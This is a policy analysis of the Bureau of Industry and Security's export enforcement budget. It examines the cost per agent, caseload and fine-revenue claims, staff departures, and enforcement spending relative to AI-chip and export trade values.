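The April 2026 job notice listed a salary of $143,913 to $187,093 a year. Benefits in Export Enforcement cost about half as much as pay, so an agent hired at that salary would cost the bureau roughly $216,000 to $281,000 a year. Many federal investigators also get extra pay, up to a cap, for being available outside normal hours.

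The rest pays for expenses such as office rent, travel, computers, databases, contractors and the department's central services. It also pays for agents' cars, weapons and protective equipment. The appropriations law lets BIS buy special law enforcement vehicles without the usual price limits.

The fiscal 2024 figure understates the cost of a working agent because it spreads the money over vacant positions as well as filled ones. Export Enforcement actually committed $90.9 million that year, or about $400,000 for each of the 225 to 230 people who seem to have worked there at the end of the year.

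New positions cost more than that in the requests, probably for several reasons. Recruits need training and equipment that existing staff already have, and some of the new posts are abroad. Prices also rose between 2024 and 2027, and BIS may have expected to use part of the $106 million to cover some of the higher costs of existing programs.

The $692,000 figure shows most clearly how this kind of division can mislead, because the $36 million also had to cover higher costs for existing staff. If the 52 new positions cost $469,000 each, as in the request, they used about $24 million and left about $12 million for those higher costs.

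The fiscal 2027 request includes about $485,000 per position for agents, officers abroad and support specialists. If the rest of the enforcement increase is for the 57 analysts, they cost about $475,000 each, even though analysts don't need guns, cars or a place at the academy. The analysts' share may include expensive data and software, or higher costs for existing staff.

Congress would also have to fund the staff who support the agents. If it provided the $179 million for enforcement and the $11.7 million for engineers, each of the 290 agents would cost about $658,000, including their support staff. As long as BIS keeps the same mix of staff, this figure is better than $484,000 for estimating how many agents a budget increase would add. At that rate, an extra $10 million would pay for about 15 agents.

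Costs in later years could be higher or lower. BIS would no longer have to buy the initial equipment, but it would have to pay everyone for the full year, and staff who started in junior jobs would get promotions. To keep the agents, the bureau would therefore need Congress to maintain most of the higher funding.

### The staff agents depend on

In 2025, the 33 technical staff who made license determinations served about 150 agents, or one staff member for every 4.5 agents. They also helped the agents get warrants. GAO reports that BIS processed 3,411 license determinations in fiscal 2023, 54 percent more than ten years earlier. For 33 people, that would be about two a week each.

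In its fiscal 2026 submission, the bureau wrote that it needed at least 19 more technical staff to keep a "similar personnel ratio" after hiring 193 agents. That would have meant 52 technical staff for 343 agents, or one for every 6.6 agents, compared with one for every 4.5 before. Keeping the existing ratio would have taken about 42 more. Unless the technical staff became much faster, agents would have waited longer for determinations.

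Enforcement positions may already be growing faster than technical ones. Congress added 52 enforcement positions for fiscal 2026, while the rest of the bureau seems to have had no more positions than in fiscal 2024. BIS could have moved existing jobs to technical work, but the fiscal 2026 law doesn't appear to have funded many new engineers. The fiscal 2027 request includes 38 new engineers, which would help, but it also includes more than seven new agents for each of them.

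BIS had 40 analysts, about one for every four agents. Analysts look for suspicious patterns in trade data, intelligence and banks' reports. By December 2024, they had reviewed more than 1,400 bank reports flagged for possible export evasion and used more than 160 of them to start or advance cases or to prepare additions to the Entity List.

Software can sometimes do more for this work than additional staff. Axelrod said BIS could screen only about 800 license applications a year when it compared the foreign parties in them with intelligence records by hand. An automated system introduced in October 2024 screened more than 7,300 in two months and found over 420 that needed a closer look. Staff still have to examine those, so better software can also create a need for more people.

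The number of lawyers also limits how many cases the bureau's agents can bring. Lawyers in the Office of Chief Counsel handle civil cases, and federal prosecutors, whom the Justice Department pays, handle criminal ones. A larger BIS budget does not give the Justice Department more prosecutors, so some of the additional criminal cases could be delayed.

It is hard to judge whether BIS has asked for the right number of agents. In 2016 it assessed its workload and made a five-year staffing plan, but GAO found no mention of the plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials told GAO that volatile funding discouraged them from forecasting beyond the annual request. In March 2024 the bureau completed another assessment, which called for more enforcement and technical staff, but the bureau did not give GAO the model behind the numbers. The agents' workload makes it fairly clear that BIS needs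 more of them, though the case for exactly 193 or 290 is weaker.

### Departures in 2025 and 2026

The best available count of departures covers the whole bureau. A Bloomberg analysis, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*, found that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, since 2024. Bloomberg used federal personnel data, agency records and changes to LinkedIn profiles.

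The number is consistent with GAO's. A loss of 101 people at 19 percent implies a starting staff of about 532, and the bureau had 533 filled positions at the end of fiscal 2024. The loss would have left about 430 people in the spring of 2026, when Congress had already funded about 630 positions, so nearly a third of the jobs would have been empty. The average for fiscal 2025, 497 full-time equivalents, reflects only part of this decline because many people worked for only part of the year.

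Bloomberg does not seem to have counted agents separately. If Export Enforcement lost the same share of its staff as the rest of the bureau, about 43 people left the unit, and the number of agents fell from 150 to about 120. The actual losses could easily have been smaller. The bureau still reported 150 agents in mid-2025, though it may have repeated an older figure.

The enforcement budget also seems to have avoided the cut that the White House made in March 2025. Peters told Congress that Export Enforcement received $87 million for fiscal 2025, slightly more than the year before. If Export Enforcement actually had that much to spend, the bureau must have cut the $20 million from its other work. That would have protected the agents' jobs, but not those of the engineers and licensing staff they depend on.

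Some of the people who left were senior. Reuters reported the retirement of Dan Clutch, acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement, in August 2025. Kevin Kurland, who had held several high-level posts during 28 years at the bureau, left that December. New agents can't easily replace such people, who know how earlier cases succeeded or failed and have contacts at other agencies.

In a letter on 29 July, Senator Warren (2026) asked Lutnick and Kessler how many employees had left BIS since 20 January 2025, how many of their jobs the bureau had refilled and how many it was eliminating. She asked for answers by 12 August, but no reply appears to be public. The letter's figure of a roughly 20 percent staff loss covers the whole Commerce Department, so it is not independent evidence about BIS or its agents.

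Warren also linked the departures to slower licensing. The average processing time was 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. But the bureau's annual report gives an average of 60 days for 2024, before most of the departures, so staff losses in 2025 can't explain most of the increase. They may have slowed licensing more since then.

It is also unclear whether the administration moved any BIS agents to other duties. Several federal law enforcement agencies, including some that work with BIS on export cases, lent agents to immigration enforcement in 2025. BIS may therefore have had less help from those agencies, even if it kept all its own agents on export work.

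### How many agents the 2026 money added

Congress funded 52 more enforcement positions for fiscal 2026. If BIS divided them roughly as it had proposed in its request, 35 to 45 were for special agents and the rest for officers abroad and support staff. The bureau would then have 185 to 195 agents if it could fill every job.

When Peters testified on 24 February 2026, a month after the President signed the law, hiring was still only planned and the unit's resources were "spread thin". Hiring seems to have sped up by April. Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026) cites a 3 April article about the bureau's "hiring spree" in *Global Investigations Review*, a trade publication. Axelrod, by then a partner at the law firm, said that more agents would mean more investigations and eventually more enforcement actions.

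The bureau's annual report describes "a major ramp-up" of enforcement staff in 2026 but gives no number. Sheppard Mullin wrote in June that agents hired in fiscal 2026 were already working on cases. That was less than five months after the law passed, too soon for most people who were new to the work and started after January. The bureau probably either hired these agents from other agencies or began hiring before it had the money.

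The unit probably had between 120 and 195 agents at work in late 2026. The low end assumes that it lost agents at the same rate as the rest of the bureau lost staff and hired nobody, which is clearly too pessimistic. The high end assumes that it replaced everyone who left and filled every new job within months of a late budget, which is also unlikely. About 150 is still a reasonable working figure, but it could be off by a few dozen in either direction.

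## Caseloads, penalties and whether agents pay for themselves

The administration's two main arguments for hiring more special agents are that the existing ones have too many cases and that agents bring in more in fines than they cost. The first is probably right, although BIS has published little to support its figures. The second holds only in years when BIS settles a very large case. Fines equaled about 13 percent of the enforcement budget in fiscal 2024 and more than twice the budget in fiscal 2025, with roughly the same number of agents.

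### The workload argument

In its fiscal 2026 submission, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, while FBI and HSI agents on similar export work typically had 6 to 10. The submission's executive summary gives an average of 26 cases per agent, plus another 19 leads. BIS does not explain the difference. The average for field agents would normally be the higher of the two, because it leaves out supervisors and headquarters staff, so the figures probably come from different dates or use different definitions.

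BIS expected 193 more agents to bring the average down to between 6 and 10 cases per agent, but the arithmetic supports only the upper end of that range. If 150 agents have 23 cases each, there are 3,450 cases, and 343 agents would have about 10 each. Getting down to 6 would take 575 agents. If 25 of the original 150 are managers who carry no cases, the average after hiring would be about 9.

The calculation also assumes that the number of cases stays the same, which is unlikely. BIS wrote that agents' heavy workload keeps them from addressing many potential violations, so new agents would presumably pursue some of them. The table shows how much this assumption matters.

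| Assumption | Total cases | Cases per agent with 343 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 23 cases per agent now, no new cases | 3,450 | 10 |
| 26 cases per agent now, no new cases | 3,900 | 11 |
| 23 cases per agent now, half of the leads become cases | 4,875 | 14 |
| 23 cases per agent now, all of the leads become cases | 6,300 | 18 |
| New agents take on as many cases as existing ones | 7,889 | 23 |

The hiring could still have succeeded if caseloads stayed above 10, because BIS would be investigating more suspected violations. Gregory Dunlap, who used to run the bureau's Los Angeles field office, expected a larger budget to bring both faster investigations and scrutiny of more exporters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). But agents who take on new cases have less time for existing ones, so BIS would have to choose how far to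 pursue speed and how far to pursue wider scrutiny.

*BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the 57 additional analysts in the fiscal 2027 request would generate leads, which would increase the number of new cases. If the total nevertheless stayed at 3,450 cases, the agents Congress funded for fiscal 2026 would reduce the average caseload to about 18 per agent, and the 290 in the 2027 request would reduce it to about 7.

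### Do the agencies count cases alike?

BIS doesn't define a case in its submission or give a source for the FBI and HSI figures. The agencies may well count cases differently. BIS agents work on civil cases as well as criminal ones, while the FBI deals mainly with crimes. The agencies also investigate many export cases jointly, and each may count the same case as its own. An agency that opens a case for every suspicious shipment will have higher caseloads than one that waits for evidence of a crime.

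The bureau's results suggest that many of its cases are small or at an early stage. In fiscal 2024 it brought nearly 70 administrative enforcement actions, and 42 were orders denying export privileges to people already convicted in court. That left fewer than 30 others, or about one for every five agents. Some cases end in criminal charges or a warning letter instead, but most of the 3,450 cases evidently do not lead to a penalty in any given year.

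A caseload also depends on how long cases stay open, not just on how many are opened. If the average case stays open for two years, 3,450 open cases mean about 1,700 new ones a year, compared with about 860 if the average is four years. An agent could have 23 open cases because new violations keep arriving, or because old cases are waiting for an engineer's license determination or a prosecutor. More agents would help with new violations but wouldn't do much to shorten those waits. BIS does not appear to have published how long its cases take.

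GAO found a similar weakness in the workload figures the bureau gave it, which showed how much the volume of activities had grown but not how long each activity took or how many people it required.

The workload argument may still be right. Officials of both parties have described the agents as overstretched, and even if half the bureau's cases were trivial, each agent would still have more than the 6 to 10 cases that BIS gives for agents at the other agencies. But the comparison does not show how many agents BIS needs.

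### The revenue argument

In the same submission, BIS wrote that each special agent had generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. Sheppard Mullin quotes Lutnick telling Congress that agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually". In April 2026 he told senators that BIS "earns significantly more money than we spend" and cited $308 million in fines for the previous year, according to Rev's transcript, *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*.

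At $3.3 million each, 150 agents would produce about $495 million a year. For fiscal year 2024, the last full year before the submission, BIS reported just over $6.5 million in civil penalties and nearly $5 million in criminal fines. That is about $77,000 per agent, well below the roughly $400,000 that each enforcement employee costs. BIS lists these results directly after the $3.3 million average without noting the gap.

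Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Peters (2026), who heads Export Enforcement, put criminal and administrative penalties at $192 million for fiscal 2025. The totals below cover different periods and differ somewhat in what they include. The last column gives the largest known single penalty that BIS imposed in each period.

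| Period | Penalties | What they include | Largest BIS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | About $11.5 million | Civil and criminal | – |
| 2024 | $16 million | All monetary penalties | – |
| Fiscal 2025 | $192 million | Civil and criminal | Cadence, $95 million (49%) |
| Calendar 2025 | $324 million | Civil and criminal | Cadence, $95 million (29%) |
| October 2025 to mid-April 2026 | $258 million | Civil only | Applied Materials, $252 million (98%) |

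The figures for fiscal and calendar 2025 are hard to reconcile. The two periods share nine months, so the last three months of 2025 would have to account for at least $132 million of the calendar-year total. Almost none of that can be civil penalties, because BIS imposed only about $6 million of them between October and mid-April, excluding the Applied Materials settlement. Either courts imposed very large criminal penalties late in the year, or the calendar-year total includes something that Peters counted separately, such as forfeitures. Lutnick's $308 million matches neither total.

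Whether agents bring in "3 to 10 times their cost" depends on the year and on what counts as the cost.

| Fines compared with | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 agents at $400,000 each | 0.2 times | 3.2 times |
| The Export Enforcement budget | 0.1 times | 2.2 times |
| All the money BIS had available from that year's funding | 0.1 times | 1.1 times |

Lutnick's lower figure is therefore about right for fiscal 2025 if agents are the only cost counted. It is too high if the cost also includes the analysts, officers abroad and other enforcement staff who help produce the fines. The upper part of his range may come from the $3.3 million average, which is about eight times the cost of an agent.

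Peters makes the comparison more favorable by adding more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, for a total of $278 million against an enforcement budget of $87 million. Including the forfeitures is reasonable because they take money or property from offenders, but restitution compensates victims and is not normally government revenue.

A single year is a poor test of whether enforcement pays for itself. Over fiscal 2023 to 2025, known fines came to at least $503 million, nearly twice Export Enforcement's $259 million budget. This figure includes only one penalty from fiscal 2023, $300 million against the disk-drive maker Seagate, because no total for that year is available. The fines equaled about 90 percent of what the whole bureau had to spend from its annual funding over the three years. If every dollar of the fines counts as income from the bureau's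 work, enforcement paid for itself over this period and the bureau as a whole roughly broke even.

### A few very large cases

The Seagate and Cadence penalties account for $395 million of the $503 million in known fines over the three years. Without them, the fines would have covered about 40 percent of the enforcement budget, or somewhat more if the smaller fines from fiscal 2023 were included.

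The longer-term average depends just as much on a few cases. BIS had perhaps 110 agents on average between fiscal 2012 and 2024, so $3.3 million per agent a year implies total penalties of about $4.7 billion. In March 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which had illegally sold American technology to Iran, agreed to $1.19 billion in civil and criminal penalties. (The bureau's submission wrongly dates the settlement to March 2018.) ZTE then broke the agreement and paid another $1 billion in 2018. If the average includes both ZTE penalties and Seagate's, two companies account for more than half of the 13-year total. BIS does not list the other cases or show how it calculated the average.

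Typical penalties are much smaller. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Actions See Record Penalties, Tougher Policies*, on the bureau's 2023 results, lists the $300 million penalty alongside others of $2.77 million and $3.3 million. In the past year or so, BIS has also fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers to companies on the Entity List. Bosch settled for $36 million in penalties over microelectronics and automotive software that reached a company on the list.

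The record pace in fiscal 2026 comes almost entirely from one case. Without the Applied Materials settlement, the civil penalties that Sheppard Mullin counts for the first six and a half months would be about $6 million, or $11 million at an annual rate. Penalties were $6.5 million in fiscal 2024, part of a period whose penalties Kessler called "anemic" in his testimony. When Lutnick told senators in April that he expected more than $250 million in fines for the year, the Applied Materials settlement had already brought in that amount. Kessler said in July that administrative penalties in 2026 were already double those for all of 2025, and the settlement may explain the whole increase.

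Fines depend more on the value of the transaction than on the number of agents. The law caps civil penalties at about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the illegal transaction, whichever is higher. Applied Materials received the maximum, which implies that the equipment was worth about $126 million. An equally difficult investigation of a smuggler who shipped $500,000 of goods could have led to a civil penalty of at most $1 million, unless there were several violations.

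Penalties are a bad basis for planning a budget because salaries are due every year, while the large settlements came in 2017, 2018, 2023, 2025 and 2026, with little in some of the years between. Low penalties in fiscal 2024 would not have justified dismissing most of the agents, and one settlement in February 2026 does not justify doubling their number.

### What an additional agent would bring in

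The question before Congress is how much more the government would collect if it hired more agents. Even a reliable average would not show this, because the marginal return could be well below it. BIS presumably already assigns its agents to the most important cases. It would probably have pursued ZTE and Applied Materials whether it had 100 agents or 300, so additional agents would work on cases it now puts aside, many of them smaller.

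The marginal return could also be high. A violation worth hundreds of millions of dollars may look like a minor discrepancy in shipping records until someone has time to examine it, and overworked agents may miss it. BIS argues roughly this in its submission, predicting that large penalties "will become more frequent" with many more agents. Additional staff could also finish large cases before witnesses disappear or the legal deadline for bringing charges passes. The deadline is five years, and Peters has supported extending it to ten, according to Sheppard Mullin. A longer deadline could raise penalties without any new agents.

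Past figures do not show a clear link between the number of agents and fines. BIS had about 100 agents when it settled with ZTE and about 150 in fiscal 2024, when fines were low. Fines were about 17 times higher in fiscal 2025, although the number of agents had hardly changed and may have fallen.

The administration's tougher policy and cases that began years earlier better explain the 2025 increase. In March 2025 Lutnick promised exporters a "dramatic increase in enforcement and fines", according to Global Relay's *Lutnick promises tougher export-control regime as BIS offers compliance tips*. Because large cases take so long, the agents hired in 2026 may not produce many large penalties before the end of the decade.

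The 290 agents in the fiscal 2027 request would cost about $191 million a year, including their analysts, engineers and other support. To pay for themselves, they would have to bring in that much each year beyond what existing staff would have collected. That is roughly two more penalties the size of Cadence's every year, or three more the size of Applied Materials' every four years. This is possible, but BIS has imposed only a handful of penalties that large since 2012.

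BIS could test the claim that agents pay for themselves better than outsiders can. It knows which agents opened which cases, when each field office gained or lost staff, and how many leads it closed because nobody had time for them. It could check whether offices that gained staff went on to bring in more penalties than offices that did not. The bureau has not published such an analysis.

### Fines imposed and fines collected

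The totals above are mostly fines imposed, which the government may collect much later or not at all. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats imposed and collected penalties as interchangeable, comparing the $324 million "imposed" for 2025 with penalties "collected" in an earlier period.

With large settlements, the penalties imposed in a year can differ widely from the money received. BIS suspended $300 million of ZTE's $1.19 billion settlement in 2017, which the company would owe only if it violated the agreement. Seagate's settlement let it pay $15 million every three months for five years, starting in October 2023. In fiscal 2024, BIS imposed only $6.5 million in new civil penalties, but Seagate was due to pay $60 million from its settlement the year before. Counting money received would therefore lower the total for fiscal 2023 and raise the total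 for fiscal 2024 substantially.

Adding up the penalties that each agency announces can also count the same money twice. Cadence owed $95 million to BIS and nearly $118 million in criminal fines and forfeitures, but the agencies credited part of each payment toward the other. The company had to pay just over $140 million in total, so the combined figure of about $213 million overstates what it owed by about half.

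BIS will probably find it harder to collect penalties from smugglers than from large manufacturers. Applied Materials can pay a $252 million settlement, but a shell company that forwards servers to China may have no assets in the United States, and its owners may be abroad. If BIS uses its new agents mainly against chip smugglers, the use the budget's supporters emphasize, it may stop more dangerous shipments but collect less per case.

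BIS does not keep the fines, which generally go to the Treasury, so the revenue argument is about whether the government as a whole collects more in fines than it spends on agents.

### Credit shared with other agencies

Criminal fines and forfeitures depend on federal prosecutors and often on FBI or HSI agents, whose cost does not appear in the bureau's budget. A fair calculation would either include part of their cost or credit BIS with only part of the criminal fines.

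The ZTE settlement is the largest example. Its $1.19 billion included $661 million for BIS (counting the suspended amount), about $430 million for the Justice Department and about $101 million for the Treasury Department, but the bureau's submission describes the whole amount as penalties that BIS imposed.

The same problem arises in smaller cases. In 2023 the Commerce, State and Justice departments fined the 3D printing company 3D Systems a combined $25 million or more for illegal exports, some of them to China. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS's settlement was $2.7 million of this, or about 11 percent. Crediting the bureau's agents with the whole amount instead of BIS's share would make them look about nine times as productive.

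No one can divide the credit for a penalty precisely among the agencies involved. A BIS agent may have done most of the work on a case that ended in a criminal fine, and the State Department may have collected money because of evidence BIS found. But if BIS, HSI and the Justice Department each told Congress that the full fine had paid for their own staff, they would count the same money three times.

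### Do more agents mean fewer violations?

No published study appears to have tested whether additional BIS agents reduce illegal exports. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many violations occur. More agents will usually find more of them, so recorded violations could rise even while actual violations fall.

GAO's figures come closest to testing whether agents pay for themselves, but they measure only the bureau's activity. BIS counted 1,403 cases and preventive actions in fiscal 2013 and 1,846 in fiscal 2023, an increase of 32 percent. These included detentions, seizures, warning letters and cases that led to charges. Enforcement positions rose by 44 percent over roughly the same period, so the number of actions per position fell from about 8.2 to 7.5. The number per full-time equivalent, which reflects staff actually at work, rose from about 8.3 to 9.1, though the first ratio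 uses fiscal 2014 staffing because the 2013 figure is missing.

More staff thus seem to have produced more activity, roughly in proportion, which is some evidence that BIS can use more people. It is not evidence that violations fell, and a warning letter counts as much as a case against a major smuggling network. The bureau also had more to enforce by 2023, especially after the new controls on Russia, so activity might have increased anyway.

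Research on ordinary crime gives some support to the idea that agents deter violations. Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a harsher punishment does, and studies of American cities tend to find less crime where there are more police. It is less clear whether this applies to export violations. A company that depends on selling to the United States government has a lot to lose if it is caught, but a foreign broker working for a military buyer may expect never to face an American court.

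The chance of being caught matters because civil fines have a legal maximum. Suppose an exporter would make a profit of 40 percent on an illegal sale and faces a fine of twice the sale's value. If it weighed only the profit against the fine, the expected fine would exceed the profit once the chance of being caught was above 20 percent. At a 5 percent chance, the exporter would come out well ahead on average. Prison, lawyers' fees and the loss of export privileges would change the calculation. Congress can strengthen deterrence by raising either the chance of detection or the penalty.

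Peters wants both, and told Congress that the current maximum fines are too low to deter violators. He compared them with the maximum of about $1.2 million per violation under the law on arms exports. The difference matters mostly for small transactions, because a fine of twice the value of a sale already exceeds $1.2 million once the sale is worth more than about $600,000. A higher maximum would matter most in cases about technical know-how or cheap but sensitive parts, where the price is a poor measure of the harm.

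Higher fines would cost the government much less than hundreds of agents, but they would do little to deter people who expect not to be caught or who can't pay. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the government has slowed its training and outreach while penalties have risen. Companies that break the rules because they misunderstand them may respond better to guidance than to fines or agents.

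### Prevention as the purpose

Supporters of a larger budget answer doubts about the fines with a good point: Congress did not create the bureau to make money. Keeping advanced chips from a foreign military may be worth far more than any penalty, but penalty totals don't include that benefit. Kessler and Peters both put national security first in their testimony and use the fines as a secondary argument.

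Fines alone understate the bureau's enforcement work in fiscal 2024. They totaled under $12 million, but Export Enforcement also completed more than 700 detentions of goods worth over $313 million, about 27 times as much, and more than 2,600 seizures. By the end of calendar 2024, the joint strike force on advanced technology had brought 26 criminal cases, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review*.

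A detention is a temporary hold while officials check a shipment, which they may then release, so the $313 million is not the value of illegal exports prevented. Customs officers usually do the physical stopping, so BIS shares the credit here too. The 2,600 seizures in one year are more than all the preventive actions and charged cases that GAO lists for the year before. Either seizures rose sharply or the two documents count them differently.

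Fines and criminal enforcement can move in opposite directions. JD Supra's *Review of 2025 Trade Enforcement* describes 2025 as a slower year than 2024 for criminal trade enforcement, which it attributes to the change of administration, while BIS's administrative enforcement increased. If Congress judged the agents mainly by their fines, it would encourage BIS to pursue large American companies with valuable sales and the means to pay, and to neglect small smuggling networks that may do more damage. Some large companies do cause serious harm, and both Applied Materials and Cadence supplied customers on the Entity List, but the cases that bring the largest fines will not always be the most harmful.

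Successful deterrence would also reduce the fines, because companies that expected to be caught would be more careful and BIS would eventually have fewer large violations to penalize. Its agents would then appear to bring in less money even though they were doing their job better. The revenue and deterrence arguments can both hold for a few years, while BIS works through old violations, but they are harder to combine after that.

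No realistic number of agents could check most exports. Matthew Axelrod, who ran enforcement under President Biden, said in a speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that there were more than 32 million exports of items with both civilian and military uses in 2021. That is about 213,000 exports per agent with 150 agents, and about 93,000 with 343. He concluded that BIS could not protect American technology "through investigation alone" and had to set priorities.

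Some other tools, such as the Entity List, need few agents. The bureau added 465 entries to the list in 2023, but Warren wrote in July 2026 that it had added none since 9 October 2025. She also cited reports that it had declined to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Fines reached record highs during the same period, so they are a poor guide to how much the bureau is doing to prevent illegal exports.

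## Enforcement spending compared with the value of the chip trade

Supporters of a larger BIS budget often compare it with the value of the trade the bureau polices. Export Enforcement's $122 million for fiscal 2026 comes to as little as $60 per $1 million of trade if the total includes all US goods exports, and as much as $14,500 if it includes only goods exported under a BIS license.

### Which trade to count

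The table shows the ratio for six measures of the trade, first with the $122 million and then with the $301 million the administration has requested for fiscal 2027.

| Trade counted | Value | Spending per $1 million of trade, fiscal 2026 | Spending per $1 million of trade, 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods shipped under a BIS license | $8.4 billion (fiscal 2023) | $14,500 | $35,800 |
| Goods shipped under a license or a license exception | $26.6 billion (fiscal 2023) | $4,600 | $11,300 |
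| US semiconductor exports | About $55 billion a year | $2,200 | $5,500 |
| License applications BIS approved | $170.8 billion (fiscal 2023) | $710 | $1,760 |
| Nvidia's worldwide data center sales | About $190 billion (2025) | $640 | $1,580 |
| All US goods exports | $2,018 billion (2023) | $60 | $150 |

The license figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The total for all exports comes from *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Nvidia's sales figures come from its financial results, and the semiconductor figure is a rough average for recent years.

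Most of the trade figures are older than the spending figures. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* noted in 2026 that BIS had not published an annual report for 2024 or 2025. BIS has since published its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*, which counts about 30,500 license applications processed in calendar 2025 but does not give their value in its main text. The fiscal 2023 enforcement budget of $85.8 million matches the license data better, and using it would make the ratio about $10,200 for goods shipped under license and $500 for approved applications.

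**Goods shipped under license** are the narrowest measure, and most of them are not chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023* gives export values for three groups of items that used to be on the State Department's list. Exports of military goods were worth $8.0 billion (46 percent under a BIS license), firearms $1.2 billion (64 percent) and spacecraft $1.1 billion (41 percent). If those percentages are shares of value, the three groups made up about $4.9 billion, or 57 percent, of all licensed exports that year. The leading buyers of the military goods included Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, which are not the countries of concern in chip enforcement. This measure also leaves out smuggled goods, which are shipped without the required license.

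Including exports made under license exceptions makes the measure broader. A license exception lets exporters ship certain controlled items without applying for a license, as long as they meet its conditions. Exporters shipped more than twice as much under exceptions as under licenses.

Approved license applications were worth 20 times as much as the goods shipped under license. Part of the gap probably exists because a license usually lasts several years and companies ask for more than they expect to sell, in case an order grows. Some deals also fall through. But licenses can cover re-exports between foreign countries and goods made abroad, which never appear in US export data, so a license with no recorded shipment may still have been used.

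The gap is especially clear for Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS approved 2,641 licenses involving them between 2018 and 2023, worth about $335 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). That is about $56 billion a year, more than six times the value of all US exports shipped under BIS licenses to all countries in fiscal 2023. It is hard to tell how much of the $335 billion turned into sales, because the BIS statistics page lists only one study of how fully exporters use their licenses, and it covers 2014.

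A few very large applications can also change the total substantially. In fiscal 2023, approved applications averaged $5.2 million and denied ones averaged $85 million. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, adds that the bureau's totals do not show what share of the items are highly sensitive.

**US semiconductor exports** are a poor measure of the trade covered by the AI chip controls. They include many ordinary chips that need no license for most destinations, and they leave out most of the trade in AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, and a chip that goes from Taiwan to a server maker in Malaysia never enters US export statistics. American rules can still apply to that chip, because the "foreign direct product" rules cover certain goods made abroad with American technology. Even when a company assembles the server in the United States and exports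 it, trade statistics count it as a computer.

Nvidia's data center sales are a rough stand-in for worldwide sales of controlled AI chips. They include networking equipment and chips that are not controlled, and they leave out Nvidia's competitors. A large share are not exports, because American companies buy the products for data centers in the United States. However, a smuggler can also buy chips from a dealer in California and ship them abroad.

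The last candidate, **licensed sales of AI chips to China**, is missing from the table because no total appears to have been published. Sales may have been close to zero for much of the period, given Lutnick's April 2026 testimony that Nvidia had sold no H200 chips there. If licensed sales were $1 billion a year, the ratio would be $122,000 per $1 million of sales, and if they were $20 billion, it would be $6,100. Under a complete ban that everyone obeyed, sales would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. Stricter controls therefore make enforcement spending look more generous, while also giving smugglers more to gain.

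The spending figure also covers much more than chips. None of the first ten convictions that BIS lists for fiscal 2025 was about AI chips. If, for illustration, a quarter of the $122 million went to chip enforcement, the ratio to Nvidia's sales would be about $160 instead of $640.

### Changes since 2022

Sales of AI chips have grown far faster than the enforcement budget. The table compares Nvidia's data center sales with funding for Export Enforcement since 2022, when the United States first put broad controls on advanced chips for China. Nvidia's financial years end in late January, so the table lists each under the calendar year it mostly covers. The 2022 enforcement figure is an estimate that assumes Export Enforcement received about 44 percent of the bureau's total funding.

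| Year | Nvidia's data center sales | Enforcement funding | Spending per $1 million of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $15 billion | About $72 million | $4,800 |
| 2023 | $48 billion | $86 million | $1,800 |
| 2024 | $115 billion | $86 million | $750 |
| 2025 | About $190 billion | $87 million | $460 |

By this measure, spending fell about 90 percent relative to the trade in three years. If sales stayed at their 2025 level, the fiscal 2026 increase would raise the ratio to about $640, and the $301 million requested for 2027 would raise it to about $1,580, still below the 2023 ratio. Sales have probably kept growing, so the actual ratios would be lower.

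Export Enforcement's budget has, however, nearly kept pace with exports subject to BIS license requirements. The budget grew by 117 percent between fiscal 2014 and 2023, while the Senate subcommittee reports that those exports grew by about 126 percent after 2014.

Rule changes also affect the denominator in this comparison, the value of trade under control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) wrote in a summary of its licensing data that its policies over the previous six years had put an increasing volume of trade with China under license requirements. BIS has since begun requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within the earlier limits. It has also ended an arrangement that let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China receive American equipment without individual licenses. Both decisions immediately brought more trade under control,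 regardless of any change in sales.

A control can also shrink the trade it covers. *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), an interview summary published by TBPN, puts H20 shipments to China in 2024 at more than one million chips. Those sales were legal without a license. The license requirement that took effect in 2025 made H20 sales to China part of the trade that BIS has to police, but it also made legal sales much harder. A drop in licensed sales could then raise the ratio of enforcement spending to trade value just as the incentive to smuggle increased.

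### License applications and staff

BIS received 14,966 license applications in 2006 and 38,398 in 2023. It described this as "an over 250% increase" in its fiscal 2025 budget request, but the increase was 157 percent. The 2023 number is about 257 percent of the 2006 number, which is probably where the mistake came from.

Much of the growth in applications came from items transferred from the State Department. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 12,328 applications for the transferred military goods, 6,107 for firearms and 670 for spacecraft. These made up half of all applications, and without them there would have been about 18,800, only 26 percent more than in 2006. The growth therefore seems to have more to do with aircraft parts and guns than with chips, though the comparison is rough because some other items left the control lists in the meantime.

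The bureau has also published two totals for applications in fiscal 2023. Its annual report gives 37,943, which is 455 fewer than the total in its budget request. Both documents give the same numbers of denied and returned applications, so the whole difference is in approvals. GAO uses the lower total, which makes it possible to compare applications with staff over ten years.

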